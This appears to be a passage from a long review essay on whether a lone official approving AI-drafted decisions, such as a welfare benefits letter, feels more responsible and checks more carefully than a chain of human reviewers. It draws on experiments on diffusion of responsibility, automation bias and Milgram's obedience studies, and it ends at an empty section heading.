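# Whether a Sole Human Approver of AI Work Feels More Responsible than a Chain of Officials

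## The two arrangements and the two predictions

Many institutions require several people to agree before a serious decision takes effect. Two doctors read the same scan, two officers sign a large payment, and a public authority passes an order up through its ranks. AI systems can now do much of the preparatory work. They collect and compare the records, recommend an outcome and draft the text, and often only one person has to approve the result. The law partly explains why a person is still involved. In *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) cite Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. In their view, passive approval does not provide the oversight such rules require.

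People disagree about how being the sole approver of AI work affects a person. Some predict that an approver with no colleagues to share the burden will feel fully responsible and check the work carefully. Others predict that the approver will be tempted to approve the work with little checking because it arrives finished.

Suppose a welfare office plans to end a man's benefits because his bank records seem to show income he never declared. Under the old procedure, a caseworker gathers the file and writes the letter, a supervisor reviews both, a lawyer checks that the regulations allow the decision, and a director signs. Any of the four can stop the letter. They form a *chain of officials*, several people who in turn prepare, review and approve the same action. Under the new procedure, an AI system gathers the file, matches it against the bank records, finds the regulation and writes the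 letter. One official sees the result on a screen and clicks "accept" or "reject". This official is a *sole approver*, the one human whose consent the office needs before work prepared by a machine takes effect. Everything the system completes before the official sees the case (analysis, recommendation, draft) is *machine preparation*.

The office has removed three colleagues and, at the same time, replaced a caseworker's draft with a machine's. If the official now feels more responsible than the director used to, either change could be the cause, and comparing the old arrangement with the new one won't show which. The result also depends on whether the official is compared with the caseworker or the director. The caseworker knew the file from having built it, while the director, like the sole approver, received finished work. Three colleagues had already approved that work, so the director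 could defer to others too.

### Four combinations

Separating the two changes gives four possible offices.

| | A person prepares the letter | A machine prepares the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **One human** | One official gathers the file, writes the letter and sends it | The AI system writes the letter and one official approves it |
| **Several humans** | Caseworker, supervisor, lawyer and director handle it in turn | The AI system writes the letter, and supervisor, lawyer and director each review it |

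Comparing cells within a row isolates the effect of the machine, and comparing them within a column isolates that of colleagues. The office in the example changed both at once, moving from the lower left to the upper right. It could have bought the software and kept the supervisor, the lawyer and the director, a combination that discussions of lone approvers tend to omit.

Most studies compare only two of the four cells. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had either two humans or one human and one machine make a joint decision in a modified dictator game (a laboratory task in which players decide how to divide money with someone who has no say). The type of partner made no difference to perceived responsibility or guilt. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had participants imagine processing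 bank loans alongside either a human employee or an AI system. In both designs, adding the machine also removes the second human, much as in the welfare office. But the machine in these studies works alongside the human, whereas the office's machine finishes before the human begins. Adding up results from separate comparisons would not be enough, because colleagues might dilute responsibility for a caseworker's draft but not for a machine's, and only a study with all four cells could detect that.

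### Feeling, attribution and conduct

*Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person reports being for a decision or its outcome. *Attributed responsibility* is how responsible onlookers say that person is. *Checking* is something the official does, such as opening the file, reading the bank statements and looking for a reason why the letter might be wrong. *Deference* is accepting prepared work without a check that could have led to rejecting it, no matter how long the official spent looking at the screen. An *independent check* is stricter than ordinary checking because the second judgment is made without seeing the first. Neither arrangement in the example includes one, since the supervisor reads the caseworker's letter and the sole approver reads the machine's.

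In their engineering research on automation, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) draw a further distinction between role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone, and causal responsibility, what the person actually contributes to the result. They quantify causal responsibility as H(X|Y)/H(X), where X is the human's choice, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the human's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. It equals 1 if the person chooses independently of the machine, and 0 if the machine's output determines the choice. They conclude that where a machine far outperforms the human, the human's causal share will be small even if the organisation assigns that person a major role.

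*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a dairy in Israel that shows how far these measures can differ. A sensor alerts the control room when a milk container is empty, and the operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the thirty sensors short-circuits and signals that a full container is empty. Even so, any single alert is correct with a probability of 99.975%, while operators estimate their own chance of judging a container's state correctly at about 90%. Climbing a ladder to check takes a quarter of an hour and costs some 750 shekels in delayed production, while ruining a container costs 5,040 shekels on average. Even if the operator suspects a false alarm, the container is still empty with a probability of 99.8%. The expected loss from pressing the button is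 then around 11 shekels, against almost 750 for checking. The best policy is therefore always to comply, and the formula puts the operator's causal responsibility at zero.

The researchers then described to five employees an incident in which an operator complied without checking and about 2,000 litres of milk went to waste. The control-room operator in the group thought the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible because he could have called for advice, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar scores. Five people in one factory cannot show how common such a split is. The operator was also rating a character who had the same job as him, which is close to rating how responsible he would feel himself, but not the same.

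The three measures can part because they respond to different things. Onlookers look at who occupied the position. In an experiment in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. The finding in the title of *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* goes further, because there the blame falls on people whom no amount of vigilance would have helped. Conduct, for its part, depends on what a person expects a check to turn up. Kupfer and colleagues told some users of a hiring dashboard that they were responsible for the decision and told others that the system could make errors. Only the warning about errors led to more verification. (Telling people that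 they are responsible may fail to make them feel it, so the result bears on declared responsibility more than on felt responsibility.)

*Accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's decision to someone else, is different again. An official who knows that an auditor will read the file next month is accountable whether or not she worries about the man's benefits, and she might still worry about him if nobody were ever going to question her decision.

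Feeling responsible before a decision is different from feeling responsible after its outcome is known. Before clicking, the official may feel that the decision rests on her, and this feeling can lead her to check the bank statements. Months later the man wins his appeal because the supposed income was a loan that his brother had repaid. Whether she then accepts responsibility for the harm is a separate question, because by then she knows the outcome, others are watching, and her feelings can no longer improve the check. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) similarly links judgments of how critical a member is for a group's performance to prospective responsibility. Experiments that describe a harm and then ask who was responsible measure the later kind of responsibility, so they are weak evidence about diligence.

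### Why a sole approver might feel the full weight

Experiments on groups have repeatedly found that people feel less responsible for a decision when others share it, an effect called *diffusion of responsibility*. According to the prediction of undiluted responsibility, a person who decides alone should therefore feel fully responsible. Three mechanisms could produce this.

A person is *pivotal* if their choice changes the outcome, given what everyone else does. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes a "replacement logic" by which people in groups excuse themselves, reasoning that the harm would happen anyway and their part makes no difference. Its example is a firing squad, where one working rifle is enough to kill the prisoner, so nobody can save him by holding fire. In the welfare office, one refusal stops the letter, so officials can't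 say that refusing would have been useless, but they can say that a colleague will catch the mistake. This excuse is weaker than the rifleman's, but four people can use it for every letter, and a sole approver cannot.

The sole approver also has nobody to pass the matter to, and so must either resolve any doubt or knowingly ignore it. In their work on bystanders in emergencies, Darley and Latané observed that when only one person is present, any help "must come from him", and the pressure to act falls on him alone. With several onlookers, both the duty to help and the potential blame are shared, and each may suppose that someone unseen has already acted. Similarly, in the chain, the supervisor can leave a vague doubt for the lawyer, the lawyer can assume that the supervisor rang the claimant, and an appeal tribunal would have four people to criticise.

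Finally, the approver may see the machine as unable to bear blame. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. If the software that replaces a caseworker cannot take on her share of the blame, that share has to fall on someone else, and the approver is the nearest person. Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the imagined loan office. After learning of a discriminatory outcome, people with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 47.81 on a scale to 100, compared with 40.81 for people with a human teammate. Both ratings were far below full responsibility. A further study traced the gap to the belief that the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague. Whether people credited it with a mind did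 not explain the gap. The researchers measured responsibility only after the harm, used imaginary situations, and did not preregister the studies.

A fair objection to this last mechanism is that the approver can still share blame with people outside the approval procedure. Even if the machine cannot be blamed, the company that sold it, the manager who bought it and the minister who set the savings target can be.

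Even if all three mechanisms work as described, they produce only a feeling of responsibility. The prediction that the approver checks hard also assumes that people who feel responsible put in more effort and that this effort goes into finding errors.

### Why a sole approver might defer

The rival prediction is based on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists social welfare benefits among the areas where this bias is a growing concern. It describes two typical errors, both of which could occur in the welfare office. In an *omission error*, the official misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the system does not mark the deposit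 as a possible loan repayment, so she never wonders what it was. In a *commission error*, she follows a wrong machine instruction although other available information contradicts it. For example, she accepts the letter even though the brother's signed statement is in the file.

Trust is the most respectable cause of deference. An official who has opened fifty files and found fifty sound letters has evidence that the system is usually accurate, and opening the fifty-first will feel like a waste of time. The dairy operator was in this position, and the researchers calculated that he was right to comply. Deference therefore does not prove laziness. It becomes a problem when the system's accuracy changes without notice, or when errors cluster in unusual cases that the first fifty files did not include.

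The effort of checking is another cause. The caseworker understood the file because she had built it. A sole approver who wants the same understanding must reconstruct the reasoning from a polished letter, statement by statement, already knowing the conclusion. Volume makes this harder. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, an official can check twenty-four letters in an eight-hour day. If the system produces two hundred, she has under two and a half minutes for each and will defer on most of them, however responsible she feels. When caseworkers drafted the letters, the volume was limited because they could not write faster than the office could read.

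The options available to each official also matter. Members of the chain could pencil in a correction, ask the caseworker what she meant by "undeclared", or sign with a note of doubt. An official who can only accept or reject has no way to record a half-formed suspicion. In practice, accepting takes one click, while rejecting usually means giving reasons and starting the case again.

The two predictions conflict less than they first appear to. They contradict each other about checking, but the deference account predicts little about how responsible an official feels. It is compatible with an official who considers herself wholly responsible for letters she has barely read.

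### How often one person's check matters

Being pivotal is the only one of these mechanisms that simple arithmetic can describe, and the result supports the first prediction less than intuition suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of human drafts are wrong and that each of the four officials independently catches 60% of errors (the caseworker by rereading her own draft). The director's check changes the outcome only if the draft is wrong, the director catches the error, and the other three miss it. That happens in 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.38% of cases, or about one letter in 260. The same figure holds for each of the other officials.

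Let *q* be the machine's error rate. An equally observant sole approver changes the outcome in *q* × 0.6 of cases. The two figures are equal when *q* = 0.64%.

| Machine's error rate | Letters in which the sole approver's check changes the outcome | Relative to one official in the chain | Wrong letters that still go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.20% | about 3 times as often | 0.80% |
| 0.64% | 0.38% | equally often | 0.26% |
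| 0.2% | 0.12% | about a third as often | 0.08% |

A person's check therefore does not matter more just because no one else is checking. If the machine errs once in five hundred letters, the lone official changes fewer outcomes than the director did among three colleagues.

The general threshold is *q* = *p*(1 − *c*)^(*n* − 1), where *p* is the share of human drafts that are wrong, *c* is the chance that one official catches a given error, and *n* is the number of officials in the chain. It comes from setting the chain member's figure, *pc*(1 − *c*)^(*n* − 1), equal to the sole approver's, *qc*. With two officials instead of four, the threshold rises to 4%. With four officials who each catch only 30% of errors, it is 3.4%. The last column of the table also implies that, if approver and officials are equally observant, the sole approver's check matters more than a chain member's only when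 more wrong letters reach the public than before. The old chain let through 0.10 × 0.4⁴ = 0.26% of letters with an error in them, and the new arrangement lets through the same share exactly at the threshold.

These figures count all letters, and they are different for someone who thinks only about the wrong ones. If the sole approver spots an error, her rejection always decides the matter, whereas a chain member's catch is decisive only when the other three have missed the error, which happens 6.4% of the time. The sole approver can truthfully think "If this letter is wrong, only I can stop it" at any value of *q*. The model does not predict whether felt responsibility follows this thought or the frequency across all letters.

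Once a wrong letter has gone out through the chain, it is certain that all four officials let it pass and that any one of them could have stopped it by refusing. In hindsight, each was as pivotal as a sole approver. If responsibility depended only on being pivotal, approving alone would increase it before the act, at least where the machine errs often enough, but would make no difference after the harm.

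The model assumes that the officials' errors are independent, but dependence can move the threshold either way. If all four officials notice the same 60% of errors and miss the same 40%, no individual check ever changes anything, and the threshold drops to zero. If instead half of the errors are easy, so that each official catches 90% of them, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 30%, the average is still 60%, but one official's check now matters in 0.52% of cases. The model also assumes that the sole approver catches errors at the same rate as each official, which the deference account disputes. If machine preparation cuts her catch rate to 30% while theirs stays at 60%, the threshold doubles to 1.28%.

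The approver's beliefs also matter, because she does not know *q*. At an error rate of 0.64%, she has a better than even chance of going through a hundred letters without encountering a wrong one, and she could reasonably conclude that the system makes no mistakes. In the experiments of Falk and colleagues, people's choices followed their beliefs about whether they were pivotal, so a mistaken belief about the machine would affect her conduct just as a correct one would.

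The two predictions also leave out moral feeling. Falk and colleagues note that the replacement logic appeals only to people who judge acts by their consequences, and that someone who reasons from duty will do the right thing whether or not it changes the result. An official who reasons from duty may feel fully responsible for ending a man's benefits because her name is on the letter, whether the error rate is 2% or 0.2%, and whether she decides alone or with three colleagues.

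## Experiments in which people share a decision with other people

Working alone can make an approver feel more responsible only to the extent that sharing decisions with colleagues made her feel less so. The prediction that she will feel fully responsible therefore depends on how much a chain of officials dilutes responsibility, and on whether the director, who signs last, feels the same relief as the supervisor and the lawyer in the middle. Experiments on groups of equals give clearer results than those on chains, although chains are closer to the welfare office.

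### Groups of equals

Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002), in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, placed 122 psychology students, all strangers, in groups of two, four, six or eight. Each student answered nine multiple-choice questions alone. The group then had fifteen minutes to solve a murder mystery from clues spread among its members. The experimenter gave each group an invented result, either in the top tenth or the bottom fifth of all groups. Each member then divided 100 points of responsibility among everyone in the group, and separately rated each person's contribution from 1 to 5.

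| Group size | An equal share of the points | Share members gave themselves | Rating of own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 4.42 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 4.23 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 3.56 |

The method produces much of the pattern in the third column, so the column is weaker evidence of diffusion than it looks. Because the points had to add up to 100, there were fewer for each person as the group grew, whatever anyone felt. No students worked alone, and a lone student would have received all 100 points by definition. The contribution ratings, which had no fixed total, fell much less, and only the drop in groups of eight was statistically significant. Contribution is not the same as responsibility, but the contrast suggests that four officials could each claim about a quarter of the responsibility for a letter and still think they had done a good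 deal to produce it.

Older studies that included people acting alone give better evidence that being in a group lowers felt responsibility. As Forsyth and colleagues recount, Mynatt and Sherman (1975) found that group members made riskier choices than individuals and felt less responsible for the bad consequences. Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) found that people reported less responsibility when working in a group than when working alone, and that they also overestimated how hard they were working. An official in a chain could therefore put in less effort without noticing.

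Members of the four-person groups claimed more responsibility after a failure than after a success, giving themselves 32 points rather than 25. The four claims after a failure therefore added up to about 128. The groups of six and eight did not show this pattern, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Members rated their responsibility after they knew the outcome, not before.

### When either person can refuse

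Economists have studied how people behave when they share a decision. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe a dictator game by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) in which two people chose at the same time between a fair and a selfish division of money. The selfish division took effect only if both chose it, so either person could block it, as any of the four officials in the welfare office can block a letter. Of the people deciding in pairs, 65% made the selfish choice, compared with 26% of those deciding alone.

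If 65% of people choose selfishly and partners are paired at random, both choose selfishly in 0.65² ≈ 42% of pairs. The selfish division therefore takes effect more often when two people can veto it than when only one can (26%). The second veto would have protected the recipient only if the selfish share had stayed below about 51%, the square root of 26%.

In other dictator games, people also gave less when they shared the decision. Luhan and colleagues (2009) found that dictators passed on 23.4% of their money when deciding alone and 10.8% when deciding in teams of three. Panchanathan and colleagues (2013) varied the number of dictators from one to three, and the share they gave fell from 27.8% to 11.6% and then to 8.8%. Most of that fall came with the second dictator. If responsibility in offices follows the same pattern, a director who loses two of her three colleagues will feel only slightly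 more responsible, and almost all of the increase will come when the last one leaves.

One explanation is that each person is less likely to be pivotal, which fits the finding of Falk, Neuber and Szech that people's choices vary with their beliefs about whether they are pivotal. In the paired game, a selfish choice matters only if the partner makes it too, so each person can leave fairness to the other. Kirchkamp and Strobel list further explanations that would apply less well to an office. A selfish choice also enriches the fellow dictator, so people can regard it as a favour to a teammate, and a group offers some anonymity. An official who ends a man's benefits does not keep the money. These games measure how readily people take money when someone else could stop them, whereas an official who skips the bank statements is saving effort.

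A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Freeman and colleagues (1975) found that restaurant diners in groups tipped less on average than people eating alone, and attributed this to diffused responsibility for the tip. However, the diners had no professional duty to the waiter.

### Chains of command

Unlike a group of equals, the members of a chain have different powers. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared two positions in an experiment with real, mildly painful electric shocks. As "commanders", participants decided in each of 60 rounds whether to order a shock to another participant's hand, earning five cents for each shock. As "intermediaries", the same people heard the experimenter's order and passed it on. In both positions another person pressed the final button, except in one version of the commander's task, where a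 simple robot pressed it. Participants watched the victim's hand on a screen and later rated how responsible they felt for the outcome, from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible".

| Position | Felt responsibility, first study (40 recruited) | Felt responsibility, second study (48 recruited) |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, human presses the button | 81% | 75.6% |
| Commander, robot presses the button | 82% | 86.2% |
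| Intermediary, human presses the button | 56.2% | 55.8% |

Intermediaries felt clearly less responsible, but they still rated themselves above the middle of the scale, even though they only relayed someone else's order. Commanders, who were free to order no shocks at all, rated themselves well below full responsibility. The chain in this experiment reduced the feeling of responsibility by about a quarter to a third, far less than the division of 100 points would suggest.

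Feeling responsible was also only loosely related to how people acted. In the first study, commanders ordered about 24 shocks in 60 rounds, while intermediaries relayed about 25 of the 30 that the experimenter demanded, so victims received nearly as many shocks under the people who felt more responsible. In the second study, commanders ordered about 22 shocks and intermediaries relayed about 28. In each study, ten people acting as intermediaries deliberately withheld shocks that the experimenter had told them to pass on.

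In the second study the researchers also measured *sense of agency*, the experience of causing one's actions and their effects, by asking participants to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. People usually judge this interval to be shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. The estimates did not differ between commanders and intermediaries. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, review many such experiments and warn that time estimates and direct reports sometimes diverge, and that people tend to overrate their own agency when they report it. Their review also suggests that close cooperation tends to strengthen people's sense of agency, while a subordinate role in a clear hierarchy weakens it. Four officials who discuss each letter might therefore feel more responsible than four who pass it upwards without discussion.

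Training may matter too. Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain* describes a Brussels study of 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, in which the effects of coercion appeared to extend to both groups. But one of the researchers, Axel Cleeremans, cautions in AlphaGalileo's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* that the army trains officers to take responsibility and that an earlier study had found a weaker sense of agency in low ranks. A director and a junior caseworker might likewise differ in their sense of agency because of training or rank, even before they review a case.

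Researchers have studied how people behave in chains for longer. Caspar and colleagues cite Kilham and Mann (1974) and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments for the finding that intermediaries obey orders to hurt someone more readily than people who give the orders or carry them out. In Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told a "teacher" to give a "learner" stronger and stronger shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the teacher did not know this. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results of 21 versions of the experiment, seven of which bear on shared decisions. Milgram had recruited the 740 participants in the 21 versions from the general public.

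| Situation of the participant | Continued to the maximum of 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Gives the shocks alone, on the experimenter's orders | 25 of 40 |
| Reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Has two fellow teachers who urge obedience | 29 of 40 |
| Has two fellow teachers who refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Gives the shocks after the experimenter has left the room | 9 of 40 |
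| Chooses the level alone, without orders | 1 of 40 |
| Chooses after two others have proposed a higher level, with the lowest of the three proposals taking effect | 7 of 40 |

The second row agrees with Kilham and Mann. Almost everyone kept helping when another hand was on the switch.

### The last signature

The director is the last person in the welfare office's chain, but she makes a decision, whereas the last person in a military chain carries out an order. She does not fully match either the commander or the intermediary in Caspar's experiment. She can refuse as freely as the commander, but three colleagues have already approved the letter she receives, so she may regard her signature as passing it on. If she regards it as her own decision, she already feels much of the responsibility that a sole approver would feel, since commanders with a human subordinate scored only 19 to 24 points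 below the top of the experiment's scale. If she regards herself as an intermediary, her feeling of responsibility could rise much more if she became the sole approver. However, the commander decided alone, so neither role's score measures how responsible the last of several reviewers feels.

The director's rank probably makes her position closer to the commander's. In the study by Forsyth and colleagues, students in failed groups who described themselves as the leader took 42% of the responsibility, compared with 24% for the others. In successful groups, leaders and others hardly differed. The students chose these labels after hearing the result, so some may have called themselves leader because they already felt responsible. A director holds her title before anything goes wrong, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

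Coming last does not seem to make people feel more responsible. Forsyth and colleagues describe an experiment by Zander (1971) in which boys worked in threes to make designs out of dominoes. All three did much the same work, but the boy who placed the first domino felt more responsible for the group's performance. His position corresponds to that of the caseworker in the welfare office, who opens the file and shapes everything that follows.

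People who take part in the earlier work may also act differently at the final step. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that Milgram's "teachers" never taught anything and only checked answers. In their version, 36 of 40 people who only checked answers pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. The researchers expected people who taught the learner before testing him to obey less, and their results partly confirmed this. The finding is tentative, but it applies equally to directors and sole approvers, since neither has put the file together.

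The last row of the Milgram table comes closest to a final reviewer with a veto. Two other people, both working for Milgram, went first and always proposed a stronger shock. The lowest proposal took effect, so the participant could hold the level down alone. Seven of 40 participants went along to the maximum, compared with one of 40 in the group who chose the level with nobody else involved. With so few people, the difference is statistically borderline (an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.06), and the two colleagues set an example as well as sharing the decision. Still, most participants used their veto at some point, even after both colleagues had proposed a stronger shock.

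A director probably already feels more responsible than the supervisor or the lawyer, because she has higher rank and openly has the final say. If so, comparing a sole approver with the average member of a chain exaggerates how much approving alone increases the feeling of responsibility. Earlier approvals can still make a wrong letter easier to sign, even for someone who feels that the decision is hers.

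How far these findings apply to offices is uncertain. Most participants were students or other young adults who came for a single session, worked with strangers and would never see the recipient again. The sums were small. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, the selfish option was worth two euros more to the person who chose it. No participant could lose a licence over a mistake, and none had a professional duty to a claimant. Such a duty might make the dilution of responsibility weaker than in the laboratory, while years of routine with trusted colleagues might make it stronger. Two-person flight crews and nurses who double-check medicines are better tests of these possibilities than these experiments.

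### Colleagues who raise care

The best argument for keeping more than one approver comes from Milgram (1965), *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, the number of participants who gave the maximum shock fell from 25 of 40 to 4. When two fellow teachers urged obedience, it rose only to 29. Milgram concluded that a group can free a person to act on values he already holds. The participants who stopped had presumably wanted to stop, and seeing someone else refuse made it possible.

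Haslam and Perry (2014) likewise observe that Milgram's participants, isolated in a laboratory, lacked the allies who help people resist pressure elsewhere. A sole approver lacks them too. Suppose she half suspects that the deposit in the man's account was a loan, while her manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday. In the old office she could have asked the lawyer, whose "I wouldn't sign that either" might have turned a vague doubt into a refusal. Feeling wholly responsible does not replace that support, and could even make refusing alone more frightening.

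Colleagues also watch one another, which removes some of the anonymity that Kirchkamp and Strobel list among the causes of selfish group decisions. But the effect of being watched depends on what the watcher wants. In Milgram's obedience experiments, the experimenter's presence made participants more compliant. Only 9 of 40 gave the maximum shock after he had left the room, far fewer than when he stayed. A supervisor who rewards careful refusals and one who counts finished letters would therefore have opposite effects on the claimant.

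*Working Toward the Experimenter* challenges the common view that Milgram's participants handed their responsibility to the man in charge, and proposes that they identified with his scientific goals and tried to advance them. Officials could identify with a target for reducing fraud in the same way. An official who believes that stopping payments is right might feel fully responsible and still sign a doubtful letter, whether alone or in a chain, so she would need a colleague who disagrees with her.

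## Experiments on how responsible people feel when a machine takes part

The prediction that a sole approver will feel undiluted responsibility assumes that working with a machine does not make her feel less responsible. If that is right, someone who decides with a machine should feel as responsible as someone who decides alone, and more responsible than someone who decides with a colleague. Experiments in which people rate their own responsibility are the most direct test of this, although in most of them the machine does a different job from the one it does in the welfare office.

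### A choice shared with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel had 399 people in Jena, most of them students, play one round of a dictator game for real money. A person deciding alone chose between option A, which gave her 12 euros and the recipient 2, and option B, which gave each of them 10. When two people decided, option A took effect only if both chose it, and it gave each decider 12 euros and the recipient 2. Otherwise, all three received 10. The selfish option therefore gained each decider 2 euros and cost the recipient 8.

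In a third arrangement, a computer made one of the two choices. It chose A and B as often as a randomly selected decider in an earlier human pair had, and the researchers told participants this, so someone with a computer partner faced the same odds as someone with a human partner. The person whom the computer replaced stayed in the game and could still receive the same money, but made no choice. Of the four combinations of humans and machines, the experiment left out only two people deciding together with a computer. Nobody in the experiment prepared work for someone else to approve.

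Participants rated their responsibility after choosing but before learning the result. They had to assume that the selfish division had resulted, then set one slider for their own responsibility and, if they had a partner, another for the partner's. The table gives the differences on a 100-point scale, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Deciding alone, compared with a human partner | Computer partner, compared with a human partner |
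|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) |
| Responsibility for the recipient's money | +5.5 (−4.0 to 15.1) | −3.1 (−13.7 to 7.5) |
| Responsibility for the fellow player's money | no fellow player | +18.7 (6.6 to 30.8) |
| Guilt | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

The first row counts against the prediction. If working with a computer had not made people feel less responsible, those paired with one would have scored about 14 points above people with a human partner, as those who decided alone did. The interval extends only to about 4 points above. The two differences together imply that people with a computer partner scored about 16 points below people who decided alone. Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected the opposite, because a computer has no free will and cannot suffer blame.

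The other rows weaken the evidence that sharing a decision dilutes responsibility. People who decided alone did not feel reliably more guilty, or more responsible for the recipient's money, than people who shared the decision. Selfish choices were most common in human pairs, less common with a computer and least common among people alone, but with only about sixty deciders in each arrangement, these differences could be due to chance. People who share a decision may say they played a smaller part in the outcome and still feel much the same about the person who loses by it.

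Participants felt more responsible for their fellow player's money when a computer took over that player's choice. Something similar could happen in the welfare office if the supervisor no longer reviews letters but still has to explain the team's mistakes at the end of the year. The official would then be deciding for the supervisor as well as for the claimant. The fellow player also complicates the comparison, because participants with a computer partner could still excuse a selfish choice as a favour to a teammate. They would not have had that excuse if the machine had no human beneficiary.

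Beliefs about the computer may have mattered too. Participants paired with the computer expected fewer selfish choices from their partner than participants paired with a person did, despite what the researchers had told them. Someone who expects her partner to choose fairly has less reason to think that her own selfish choice will take effect. This could have hidden a small rise in felt responsibility, although the question asked participants to suppose that both had chosen selfishly. The computer also followed a simple, open rule, unlike a system that drafts a letter for reasons the official cannot follow. Kirchkamp and Strobel left unpredictable machines to later research.

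### An error at an imagined bank

Unlike Kirchkamp and Strobel, Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference. Their four online studies, with 1,801 participants in all, were set in an imagined loan office. Participants either took the role of an employee paired with an AI system or a colleague, or read about someone else in that role. The team compared loan applications with identity documents and payslips and decided how much each client could borrow. The text did not say who did which part. Participants then learned that an audit had held the team responsible for a mistake, and they divided the responsibility between its two members on a scale of 100.

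| Mistake, and whose responsibility participants rated | Paired with an AI system | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, their own (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Loans that clients could not repay, their own (third study) | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending, their own (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Discriminatory lending, an employee called Jo's (fourth study) | 64.1 | 55.1 |
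| Falsified financial information, an employee's (second study) | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers, an employee's (second study) | 65.0 | 53.8 |

The human's rating was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI partner in all six comparisons. The size of the harm had little effect on this gap, which was nearly the same when wrong file numbers only forced another team to work overtime as when falsified information pushed clients into hardship. This consistency is the best reason to take the finding seriously despite the lack of preregistration.

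Still, participants with an AI partner took on only about half of the responsibility. In the first study, they assigned slightly more of it to the AI than to themselves. Their answers varied more than those of people with a human colleague (standard deviations of 33 and 24 points), so the average of 47.8 probably combines people who blamed themselves with people who blamed the software. The studies compared two kinds of partner and nobody in the scenarios worked alone, so they cannot show whether people feel less responsible with a machine partner than with no partner.

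The researchers attribute the gap to the AI's perceived lack of autonomy, which statistically accounted for a little under half of it in the second study (5.3 of 12.2 points). Participants rated both autonomy and responsibility on sliders between the two team members, so the shared format may explain some of the agreement between the two ratings. The third study tested whether working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and leads them to compensate by owning up to mistakes. The AI partner did not make participants feel more threatened, and those who felt threatened took on less responsibility.

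In the first study, participants who thought more highly of their team's abilities took more of the responsibility for its mistake. This is only a correlation in an imagined case, but it would be consistent with an official trusting the software, approving its letters quickly and still regarding them as her own.

### A larger share or a stronger feeling

The two sets of results disagree partly because of the scales used. In the first bank study, participants indicated who was more responsible on a slider that ran from "You" at one end to the AI system or the colleague at the other, so any responsibility they didn't assign to the AI went to themselves. Like the 100 points in the experiment by Forsyth and colleagues, the slider measures a person's share of responsibility, which can grow while her feeling of responsibility stays the same.

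Kirchkamp and Strobel had participants rate their own and their partner's responsibility on separate sliders. Participants paired with a computer rated its responsibility about 15 points lower than participants in human pairs rated their partner's, but they did not rate their own any higher.

The same pattern of answers could produce both findings. Compared with people in human pairs, participants with a computer rated themselves 2.4 points lower and their partner 15.1 points lower, so the gap between self and partner was 12.7 points wider. In a rough conversion to a single slider from partner to self, where 50 means equal responsibility, every two points of difference between the separate ratings move the mark by one. The wider gap would therefore move it by about 6 points, close to the 7 points in the first bank study. The difference in gaps was not statistically reliable in the Jena data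 (*p* = 0.13), so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that the bank studies show a stronger feeling of responsibility.

The distinction matters for the welfare office because an official might truthfully say that a wrong letter is more her fault than the software's, yet feel no more responsible for it than she did when a supervisor also signed. The prediction that she will check carefully depends on her feeling more responsible than before. A larger share of an unchanged or smaller total of responsibility would not be enough.

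### The options that remain

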